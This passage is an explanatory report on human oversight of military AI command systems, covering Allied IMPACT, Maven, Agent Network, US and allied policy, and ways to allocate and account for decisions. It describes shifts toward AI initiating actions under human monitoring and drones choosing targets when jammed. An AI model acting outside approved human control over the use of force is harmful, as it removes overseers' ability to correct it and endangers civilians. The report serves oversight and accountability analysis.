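# Human override, control handover and explainability in military AI command systems

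## What a military AI command system does

A military AI command system is software that combines information from sensors and intelligence reports into one picture of the battlefield and recommends what to do next. Some systems also direct uncrewed vehicles while a few people supervise. They support command and control (C2), which means setting military aims and directing forces towards them, and includes the people, procedures and equipment needed to do so. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) quotes NATO's definition, which centres on commanders' authority, responsibilities and activities in directing forces and carrying out orders. Trabucco and Larsen argue that recent wars have moved AI out of individual weapons and into the planning and command of whole operations. The Israeli system Gospel, for example, combines data from drones, satellites and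 sensors to help commanders choose targets quickly.

The commander holds authority over the mission and answers for its aims. The operator sits at the console and directs or supervises the vehicles and the AI. A commander might order that a harbour be protected under certain rules of engagement, which are the state's orders on when, where and how its military may use force. The operator then decides which drone should look at an approaching boat, and reports back. In a small unit one person may do both jobs, but an AI system changes them differently, taking over much of the operator's steering and watching while giving the commander ready-made options.

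### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a human's role in a decision come from debates about weapons. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a human approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a human stops it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without anyone approving or standing by to intervene.

The Pentagon makes similar distinctions in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that the operator of an operator-supervised weapon can monitor an engagement and halt it. A fully autonomous weapon selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it. US policy does not prohibit fully autonomous weapons, according to the updated *Defense Primer* (2026).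 In a separate brief of April 2026, however, the Congressional Research Service noted that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) inside an autonomous weapon.

A machine's design does not determine which mode applies. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But in 2023 the company's chief executive said that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator still makes the final decision. In practice, the military put the human in the loop, and it could move the human out again by changing a procedure, without altering the drone. The same is true of command software,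 which is more complicated because one console may run dozens of functions in different modes.

### Allied IMPACT, step by step

Allied IMPACT (AIM) is a useful example of a military AI command system because its developers described its parts publicly. Australia, Canada, the UK and the US built it through The Technical Cooperation Program, a defence research partnership that also includes New Zealand. They wanted one operator to control many uncrewed air, land and sea vehicles at once, even when the vehicles belonged to different countries. AIM is built around IMPACT, an American prototype control station. Draper, Calhoun and colleagues had already evaluated IMPACT with a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base, in *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017). *Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022), a report for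 Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, describes the seven modules the partners added.

Work at the console starts with a "play", a term from American football, where a keyword sends every player into a rehearsed role. To observe a building, an AIM operator names the type of play and the place instead of steering a drone there, and the software works out the rest. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes the sequence in IMPACT. A software agent recommends a vehicle based on factors such as travel time and fuel, and an algorithm then plans the best route around no-fly zones. Once the vehicle is under way, a monitoring program compares its progress with the plan and alerts the operator if it will arrive late.

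COMPACT, a policy tool, can check the plan against operational policies. At the 2018 exercise, those policies covered only airspace management and route separation. The developers could have added others, but at that point COMPACT did not check whether a mission was lawful or wise.

A different module, Authority Pathway, handled legal questions when the operator wanted to use a weapon. It is based on the law of armed conflict and leads the operator through nine required on-screen steps before a weapon release. It can stop an operator from skipping a step, but the quality of each answer depends on the information behind it.

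The Narrative module briefs the operator through a virtual human figure, a map and an explanation panel. It answers questions and, on request, explains why the system recommended a vehicle or a plan. The Provenance module records how a piece of data has changed, what processing it went through, and which person or program was responsible. An operator who doubts a recommendation has to ask for the reasons and the history of the data, and may not do so when busy with several plays.

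The remaining modules are Recommender and the Dynamic Tasking Module. Recommender calculates which areas to watch to catch the most threats with the least searching. The Dynamic Tasking Module lets the operator add or drop vehicles during a mission, up to hundreds of them, and keeps the vehicles connected to one another when wider communications fail.

Gaetjens and colleagues sort all this into four kinds of support, which differ in what they leave to the operator:

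| Kind of support | Examples in AIM | The operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous action | Monitoring plans; sending idle vehicles on base patrol; some high-priority tasks | None at the moment of action |
| Recommendation | Choosing a vehicle; planning a mission | Approves before anything happens |
| Step-by-step guidance | Authority Pathway's nine steps to a weapon release | Completes each step |
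| Information | Narrative's briefings and answers | Reads, asks and judges |

Command approves AIM's autonomous functions in advance, as part of the system's design, so the human authorisation comes from someone other than the operator at the console. If an idle vehicle sets off on patrol and collides with something, the operator on duty may never have made a decision about it. When an operator approves a recommendation instead, that approval is on record, even if the operator knew little about how the software arrived at the recommendation.

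### What one operator managed in 2018

The partners tested AIM in November 2018 during Exercise Autonomous Warrior at HMAS Creswell, an Australian naval base on Jervis Bay. More than 100 scientists took part. One operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles. Each vehicle usually needs a team of about four, so Gaetjens and colleagues estimate that the operator did the work of about 68 people.

That figure was calculated as 17 times 4 rather than measured. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019), the developers' own account, also shows that only six of the 17 vehicles were live and the rest were simulated. In six live trials, covering smuggling, the protection of a unit and an attack on a base, an operator with long practice on AIM ran the system while seven military experts watched and rated it. In seven further trials, the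 experts operated the system themselves for a simulated hour with 35 tasks.

Operators completed on average more than 92 per cent of the mission. They responded to an intruder in about 100 seconds and to a question from the commander in about 69 seconds, and more than 95 per cent of their answers were correct. They rated their awareness of the situation as high. Their workload stayed acceptable, partly because they dropped some less valuable tasks. Trust varied, which the developers attributed to the system's immaturity or the experts' limited understanding of it. All seven experts thought the concept could speed up an operator's response to new events, and six thought it could reduce the number of people needed.

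Those are the opinions of seven people who had just spent days with the system's builders. Pongracic and colleagues report no trial in which crews of the usual size ran the same missions, so the exercise cannot show how much better or worse one operator with AIM performs than 68 without it. Their list of measures includes the accuracy of weapon engagements and the number of policy violations, the two that bear most directly on ethical risk, but they give no results for either. The exercise did demonstrate that 22 components from 14 organisations could work together, and that one person could keep up with the combined system for about an hour under test conditions.

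AIM was a research system that its developers never intended to deploy. They had to combine modules from several countries quickly, and many features that a fielded system would need were rudimentary or missing. Gaetjens and colleagues therefore applied an Australian method for finding ethical risks to an imagined successor. The successor's software would track the operator's eyes and voice for signs of overload, and could then hold back less urgent information, pass tasks to a colleague or complete more of them itself. Machine learning would also replace the human who now watches the vehicles' sensor feeds. Both additions would take information or decisions away from the operator at the busiest moments.

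### Maven and Agent Network

By 2026 the US military was using a different kind of command system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in war and on a far larger scale. Maven grew out of a 2017 project to sort through drone footage. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that it now combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources in one display. It identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and generates a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munition. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, yellow boxes on the screen mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. In late 2024 the developers added Anthropic's language model, Claude. Commanders could then generate lists of targets by type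 and rank them by importance, and after a strike the system could review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use and has recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it.

During the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The campaign included the strike on a school in Minab, in which AI's role remains unclear. Officials quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) gave the 13,000 figure and said Maven had over 100,000 users in September, up from about 50,000 in January. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it stable long-term funding, by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September 2026. Palantir maintains that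 humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). On that account Maven has a human in the loop, but the term does not specify how long anyone looks at each targeting recommendation. A US official has said that Maven can produce 1,000 recommendations an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, does more without being prompted. Its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The system "does not autonomously select or strike targets", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply much of the technology.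 Other parts of the Pentagon are also building agents, and a Pentagon intelligence security official told Defense One that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, 2026).

The human's role may also change. In the same month, NDTV published a Bloomberg report on a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon had approved in April without announcing it. The revised text describes current practice as human in the loop and future systems as ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or human on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

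Systems built on language models differ from AIM in how they work as well as in scale. Most of AIM's modules had one narrow job. COMPACT compared a plan with a written policy, and a route planner looked for the best path under stated limits. Recommender used learning techniques, but only within a single defined task. An engineer could list each module's inputs and possible outputs in advance. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates the newer systems into three layers: the model, which interprets and reasons; the agent, which is the model plus memory, tools and a control program for taking many steps; and the deployed system, in which several agents work with human operators. An agent receives a goal but no fixed procedure. It chooses which sources to query and which tools to use, and it can delegate part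 of the work to other agents.

Because each step feeds the next, a small variation early on can change the final recommendation. An agent with memory may also behave differently from one week to the next, even if nobody has updated the software, which is one reason Agent Network is hard to test. An engineer could trace why IMPACT ranked one drone above another by looking at travel time and fuel, but the developers of a frontier model cannot fully interpret its internal workings.

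The human's job also differs, since AIM's operator directed vehicles and Maven's users mostly review targets and plans. Evidence about one job may not apply to the other, and most of the controlled experiments involved people at consoles like AIM's.

### Four difficult situations

In both kinds of system, four situations make it harder for human and machine to work together. All four appear among the seven scenarios that Gaetjens and colleagues wrote. Sources may contradict each other, as when a drone's camera shows a fishing boat where an intelligence report places an armed one, and the operator has to act on one or the other. Control of a vehicle or task may pass between human and machine, or from one command post to another, while the situation is still changing and before the new holder knows what the old one knew. The system may recommend an action but be unable to give reasons that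 the operator can understand and check in the time available. Finally, the operator may want to override the system (stop, change or replace what it recommends, does or forbids) without being sure which of the two is wrong.

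## Settling what humans must decide and who answers for it

Whether any of these four situations ends in failure depends on who was supposed to decide. For example, a patrol drone that loses its radio link and keeps following a boat is behaving as planned if command had authorised ten minutes of pursuit without contact, but is at fault if the operator was meant to approve every change of course. Before any test, an analyst therefore has to write down which decisions people must make, who makes each one, and what that person must know and be able to do at the time. Law and policy supply part of that standard, though several governments were reconsidering theirs in 2026.

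### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US rules are among the most detailed published by any government. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Several requirements concern the operator. The screen must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator before continuing.

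The directive requires only operator-supervised weapons to let the operator end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, so it does not give operators a veto over every attack. For any weapon that uses AI, a separate ethical principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, but it does not specify how quickly or by whom. The technology must also be explainable by "relevant personnel", which the directive does not define. An engineer who can reconstruct a decision a week later might satisfy that requirement even if the operator on duty did not understand the decision.

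The directive requires testing in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, including a search for unanticipated behaviour. After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work. The directive's definition of failure is broad enough to be useful for command systems. It includes human error, faulty interaction between human and machine, jamming and decoys, so a confusing screen can count as a system failure. The aim is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive gives no figure, so each project has to choose one.

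An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This definition fits a missile that goes astray, but it is harder to apply when an intelligence report wrongly describes a fishing boat as armed, because an operator who approves the strike intends to hit the boat but not to kill fishermen. An analyst of a command system needs to state explicitly that a deliberate strike based on false information counts as a failure, since this is the error such a system is most likely to produce.

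Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review, so a military cannot avoid it just by promising to keep a human in the loop. A substantial change to the algorithms, the intended targets or the operating environment requires a new review.

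Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from the review, as are some non-lethal systems and certain supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 text, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

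Command software fits awkwardly into this scheme. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons, so AIM's patrols with unarmed drones would fall outside it. Software that finds and ranks targets for a human to approve would probably escape senior review too. The directive does not apply if the software is not a weapon, and if it is part of one, the weapon can still count as semi-autonomous, because the definition allows a machine to identify potential targets and point them out to the operator as long as the operator selects the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

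Human Rights Watch (2023) raised a more basic objection, that the directive does not make clear what its central phrase, an "appropriate level" of judgment, means or who determines that level. The US government has argued in UN talks that no single level suits every weapon and every situation. That is a fair reason for the general rule to be vague, since an interceptor with four seconds to stop a missile needs different arrangements from a drone with an hour to watch a house. But a project team still has to write a specific rule for its own system.

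Teams do not always do so. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some were at an early stage. Still, an analyst should ask to see the written requirement rather than infer it from the policy.

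### The overdue revision and the new targeting doctrine

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reported in late September that the revision was still unreleased, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published one since. The changes are therefore not publicly known, and the 2023 text remains the one to work from.

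The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A system with a human on the loop can meet that definition, which doesn't require anyone to approve an action before it happens. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify a system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. In January the defence secretary had already ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Both measures reduce the supplier's say over how the military uses a system, which strengthens the case for holding the military responsible for that use.

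Congress may write a fuller definition into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but requires a system to have supervision by human operators, a method of intervening or terminating, a fail-safe that allows manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also make the senior review a legal requirement and create a database of failures and near misses. The House committee's version had less detail and left more to the Pentagon, and when Liang wrote, it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law. Even as a draft, the Senate text is a better checklist for an analyst than the directive, because a tester can check whether a system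 has each item.

The joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 is less useful as a standard. It states that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. According to NDTV, the doctrine states that AI in targeting "requires the establishment of unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not contain such guidelines. The new version of Directive 3000.09 is still unavailable, so no public document provides them.

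The doctrine is firmer on accountability. Whatever automated tool they use, commanders are responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, and for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement. But the Pentagon has not published the new text, and the only public version dates from 2018.

### British and Australian policy

Britain's main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It applies to AI throughout defence, so unlike the American directive it covers planning and command software that isn't part of a weapon. It puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022 (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability) and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. The policy paper that introduced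 those principles called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand.

By mid-2026 officials were considering lifting the requirement that humans always choose targets, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), which cited the Financial Times. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That might explain why a slower British system would lose an engagement, but it has no bearing on whether a faster one would identify targets correctly or comply with British legal obligations. Semafor reported a debate but no decision, so an assessment of a British system should record the date of the policy it relies on.

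Australia took a different approach in a 2019 paper for UN talks, which described a layered "system of control". The layers run from legal obligations through design, testing, user training and certification, and the limits set for a particular operation, to a review after the action. Humans exercise control at each layer, and no single layer has to include a person who watches the weapon and can stop it. AIM's pre-approved autonomous functions fit this pattern.

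The layered view is useful because it draws attention to decisions made months before a mission, when people have time to think. Its weakness is that people working on one layer can rely on another to catch a problem. Designers may assume that training will cover a confusing alert, while trainers assume that the designers have removed it. To use the Australian approach as a standard, an analyst has to name a decision and a person for each layer, then ask what that person knew.

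### The UN talks and the US-China understanding

International law does not yet settle the matter. States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In September 2026 IANS, citing The Washington Post, reported that the US and Russia had forced the removal of several safeguards from a draft framework. These included a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, as well as language on predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

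At the convention's review conference in November, countries agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but did not agree that it would be legally binding. A group of government experts will recommend its legal status, as Anews reported, and a binding protocol remains possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest.

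The experts must first agree on what they are regulating. Just Security noted in July that "autonomous weapons" still has no settled meaning. A treaty that defined the term narrowly, as a machine that selects and attacks targets by itself, could leave out software that proposes a thousand targets an hour for a human to approve.

Also in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI, and that advanced systems would not make independent decisions about major military operations. Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* points out that the statements gave no details of a written agreement, definition of a major operation or way to verify compliance. The understanding has some diplomatic value, but testers could not use it to pass or fail a system,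 because even one in which an officer clicks "approve" without reading would satisfy it.

### Live supervision or command in advance

These policies rest on two different ideas of what it means for a human to control a machine. One is that a person must supervise the system while it acts and be able to intervene. The Senate draft and many supporters of "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 introduced into the weapons debate around 2013, take this approach. The other is that a commander can exercise control beforehand by deciding what the system may do, where, for how long and under what conditions.

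*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) argues for command in advance, because some machine operations are too fast for a human to follow and others are too slow for anyone to stay attentive throughout. Its model is the advance care directive, in which patients set out, while they can still decide, which treatments they would accept later. A commander would similarly draw up an "advance control directive" before deploying an autonomous system. The commander would do the slow deliberation that responsibility requires before the mission, and through the directive, the commander's authority would still apply when the system acts.

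Critics of live supervision mostly argue that it takes too long and depends on unreliable communications. A person cannot assess a target in the few seconds that a missile defence system has. Radio links also fail, and Semafor reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control. A rule that requires live supervision offers no protection during such a failure.

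Defenders can reply that militaries partly choose these conditions. A designer can make a drone return home or circle when it loses contact, and a commander can limit the number of targets to what staff can examine. This reply works well for reconnaissance and planned strikes, where an hour's delay is often tolerable, but it is weak for missile defence, where the attacker sets the pace.

A different problem with command in advance is that facts can change after the commander signs. A warehouse that held ammunition in the morning may shelter families by evening. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, so someone or something has to notice the change. The protocol binds Australia and Britain, and the US has signed but not ratified it. The medical analogy is also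 imperfect, since a patient's directive governs the patient's own body while a commander's directive puts other people's lives at risk.

The second point is weaker than it seems. Devitt uses the analogy to show how authority can extend through time, and civilians do not consent to an attack under live supervision either. The change of facts is more serious. Supporters can answer that a directive may expire after a few hours, cover only a small area or require the system to stop when it detects civilians. Commanders already accept a similar arrangement when they launch a long-range missile they cannot recall, but its flight lasts minutes or hours and its target is fixed at launch. The longer the permission lasts and the more freedom the system has to choose, the more their answer depends on the machine's ability to recognise that the conditions no longer hold.

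*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, proposes two philosophical conditions that help to judge both arrangements. The first, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced to at least one person who understood what the system could do and that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A supervisor who watches a screen without understanding it does not meet the tracing condition, and even a well-drafted directive fails on tracking if the sensors cannot distinguish the situations it mentions.

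Live approval is the better default for a command system when a mistake could kill someone and there are minutes to check. Advance limits suit routine movements, periods without communications and defence against fast attacks. They should count as control only if testers have shown that the system detects the conditions that end its permission. Directive 3000.09 already combines the two, requiring time and area limits and further operator input when a weapon cannot stay within them.

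### Allocating decisions with a risk matrix

A risk matrix is a simple way to decide which arrangement applies to which decision, by scoring how bad an error would be and how likely it is. For the harbour mission described earlier, severity can run from 1 to 4, where 1 is a short delay, 2 is a damaged vehicle or missed task, 3 is exposure of the force to attack, and 4 is a wrongful death. Likelihood, the chance that an error happens and nobody corrects it in time, can run from 1 (unlikely) to 3 (likely).

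A team might then adopt these rules:

- At severity 4, a human always decides.
- At severity 3, a human decides unless an error is unlikely.
- At severity 1 or 2, the system may act within limits that command has approved, and the operator must be able to stop it if the likelihood is 2 or more.

The scores below are illustrative, for a hazy evening when some reports conflict.

| Decision | Severity | Likelihood | Who decides |
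|---|---:|---:|---|
| Send an idle drone on patrol | 2 | 1 | System, within limits command approved |
| Choose which drone inspects a boat | 1 | 2 | System; operator can stop or change it |
| Pass a drone to another command post | 3 | 2 | Operators at both posts confirm |
| Label a boat as hostile | 4 | 3 | Operator, after checking the sources; commander if they conflict |
| Fire on a boat | 4 | 2 | Commander authorises; operator carries it out |
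| Break off an attack | 3 | 2 | System or operator may stop it; only the commander may resume |

The table gives a looser result than AIM for choosing a drone, since AIM only recommended a vehicle and waited for approval, but a strict result for labelling a boat. The label largely determines whether the commander will decide to fire, even though labelling looks like clerical work that a designer might automate. If the team reserves only the final decision to fire for a human, it leaves labelling, the most likely source of error, unchecked.

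Breaking off an attack is a deliberate exception to the rules. At severity 3 and likelihood 2, it would normally require a human decision. But stopping should need less authority than starting, because the commander can usually resume an attack that someone halted by mistake, while nobody can undo a mistaken strike. The exception would not suit a system that intercepts missiles, where a halt of a few seconds can be fatal.

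The rules above treat severity 4 separately because multiplying the two scores and setting a threshold, as teams often do, would be a mistake here. An unlikely wrongful death would score 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a moderately likely dent in a drone at 2 × 2. The scores only put outcomes in order, so a death scored 4 is not twice as bad as a damaged vehicle scored 2. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Louis Anthony Cox, 2008) shows that matrices can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

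The matrix also leaves out volume. It scores one decision at a time, but an error rate that is tolerable for one strike may be intolerable for a campaign. Maven helped US forces strike about 340 targets a day in Iran. If a hypothetical one in 100 approved targets were wrong, that pace would produce more than three wrongful strikes a day. The team should therefore multiply its estimated error rate by the expected number of decisions before it settles who makes them. It should also rescore the table for each scenario, because jamming or an overloaded operator can raise a decision's likelihood score from 1 to 3. Having two groups score independently, one of them made up of operators, will expose overly optimistic scores.

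### Who answers when something goes wrong

The last column of the table assigns decisions but not accountability for the results. Gaetjens and colleagues considered two models of accountability for their imagined successor to AIM. In the first, everyone causally involved shares responsibility, which can include designers, policy writers, the officials who approved fielding, the commander and the operator. In the second, the operator counts as the commander of the uncrewed vehicles and answers for what they do, much as an officer answers for a unit.

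If an idle drone on an automatic patrol hits a fishing boat, investigators following the spread model would look at whoever approved automatic patrols, whoever chose the route planner's safety margin and whoever tested it in harbour traffic. The operator might bear little or no responsibility. Under the operator-as-commander model, investigators would start with the operator on duty.

Spreading responsibility matches how such accidents happen, and it directs repairs to the right place. It also risks leaving nobody accountable, which is the usual objection to it. A software company can blame the military's training, and the military can blame the software. This risk is real in a system assembled from many suppliers, as AIM was. The best safeguard is to name an owner for each decision in advance and keep records of what each person and program contributed. The Senate draft's requirement for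 records of target-selection data and logic would help, because investigators cannot divide responsibility for a decision they cannot reconstruct.

The operator-as-commander model avoids the confusion, since everyone knows whom to ask. It also fits military tradition, in which commanders remain responsible for the tasks they delegate. But AIM's operator has less control than an officer has over a human unit. An officer can question subordinates, train them and refuse to use those who seem unfit, whereas the operator inherits functions that somebody else has approved and may be unable to switch them off. Commanders' legal liability for their subordinates' crimes generally depends on what they knew or should have known and whether they could have prevented the crime. An operator who supervises 17 vehicles through a summary screen may be unable to meet a standard that would be reasonable for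 the officer in charge of a platoon.

Holding such an operator fully responsible makes them a "moral crumple zone", the term the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) for a person who takes the blame for an automated system over which they had limited control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

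A civilian accident shows how this can happen. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators faulted both the driver and Uber's poor oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

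The driver was at fault, but Elish's idea still applies because it concerns whether a person's blame is proportionate to their control. Uber had chosen the braking settings and had put one person alone in a car that needed constant attention but rarely any action. A military operator can be in the same position, with the added pressure of a commander waiting for an answer.

A project can use both models if they serve different purposes. The spread model should guide the investigation of causes, so that it covers designers and policy-makers. For personal responsibility, each row of the decision table should name one person, who should answer for the decision only if they had the authority to refuse, the information to judge, enough time and a working control. If any of these was missing, responsibility moves to whoever assigned the decision under those conditions. For example, if a command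 post gives an operator four seconds for each target, the officer who set that pace should answer for the errors the operator would have caught with more time.

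## Finding the ethical risks and writing the scenarios

Once a team has settled who makes each decision, it has to work out how those decisions could go wrong. Policies are little help, because trouble often comes from a combination of circumstances that no policy mentions, such as a vital message reaching an operator who is busy with something else. Gaetjens and colleagues looked for such combinations in their imagined successor to AIM and wrote up the most serious as scenarios. A scenario describes a situation in which the operator, the commander and the system face a specified difficulty. People can discuss it around a table or run it as a test.

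### How the Australian team worked

Gaetjens and colleagues began with the military setting and the decisions the system would support. They read the final technical report on AIM and its operators' training manual, interviewed six specialists and watched a demonstration in Adelaide. They then asked questions about the system under 20 topics, wrote scenarios about the serious risks and drew up findings for three audiences.

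In practice, they did not follow the steps strictly in order. They had expected the scenarios to show which topics deserved study, but the scenarios raised problems that cut across topics. They returned to the full list and found further risks to write into the scenarios. A team that copies the procedure should plan for at least two passes.

Some of the most concrete material came from problems that operators had reported at the 2018 exercise. AIM did not alert operators to incoming chat messages or let them acknowledge one, so anyone reading the logs later would struggle to tell whether an operator had ignored a warning or never seen it. Authority Pathway, the guide to weapon release, once failed to update during an engagement. The Narrative module also gave details of an engagement that Authority Pathway did not appear to have approved. These software faults are also ethical risks, because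 an operator cannot fairly be held responsible for a decision based on a false picture of the situation.

### Five facets and 20 topics

The topics come from a three-day workshop in Canberra in 2019. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, grouped them under five broad questions, which they call facets:

| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for what the AI does? | Command; education |
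| Governance | How do people keep the AI under control? | Confidence; effectiveness; human factors; integration; resilience; scope; transparency |
| Trust | What makes the AI worth trusting? | Authority pathway; data subjects; misuse and risks; safety; sovereign capability; supply chain; test and evaluation |
| Law | How can its use stay within the law? | De-escalation; protected symbols and surrender |
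| Traceability | What record is there of the AI's actions? | Accountability; explainability |

Sovereign capability is a country's ability to build a system without foreign suppliers. An authority pathway is any step-by-step guide like the AIM module of that name. Data subjects are the people whose data the system uses, and they may include its operators.

The workshop drew 104 people from 45 organisations. Fifty-six participants used an online platform to post 84 ethical claims about military AI, attach evidence and vote. The organisers kept a claim if more than 80 per cent of voters agreed with it, more than 11 people had contributed and the evidence was strong enough. They then consulted defence officials and compared the results with existing ethical frameworks before settling on the topics.

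This procedure favours concerns that most people already share. Evidence against a claim lowered its score, so a real but disputed danger could drop off the list. Devitt and colleagues present the list as the product of a single workshop rather than an exhaustive review. The law facet is especially thin, and Gaetjens and colleagues recommended widening it. They also wanted new topics for data and for contestability, people's ability to challenge a system's conclusions.

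Even so, 20 topics are too many for a small team to study equally. Gaetjens and colleagues proposed that future users first rate each topic from 1 to 3 for their own system:

- 1 means that the topic is irrelevant or the risk minimal.
- 2 means a medium risk.
- 3 means a significant risk that the team must address before deployment.

The team would study the 3s, then the 2s if it had time. For the harbour mission, the team might give confidence a 3 because the software labels boats without showing how likely each label is to be correct. Sovereign capability might get a 1 if local engineers can repair everything.

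Because the team rates the topics before studying them, it may give a 1 to a topic it has misunderstood and never look at that topic again. An outsider should therefore examine a couple of the topics rated 1, and the team should repeat the rating once it has drafted its scenarios.

### The seven scenarios

Gaetjens and colleagues wrote seven scenarios, some of them set in invented countries:

- **Conflicting information:** The system classifies the people in a building as probably children, while soldiers outside think they are enemy fighters.
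- **Transfer of tactical control:** One country lends a drone to another's command post, but the lender's rules of engagement forbid it to follow the mission across a border.
- **Limitations, explainability and overriding the system:** The software blocks a faster route for an urgent flight, and the operator cannot find out why.
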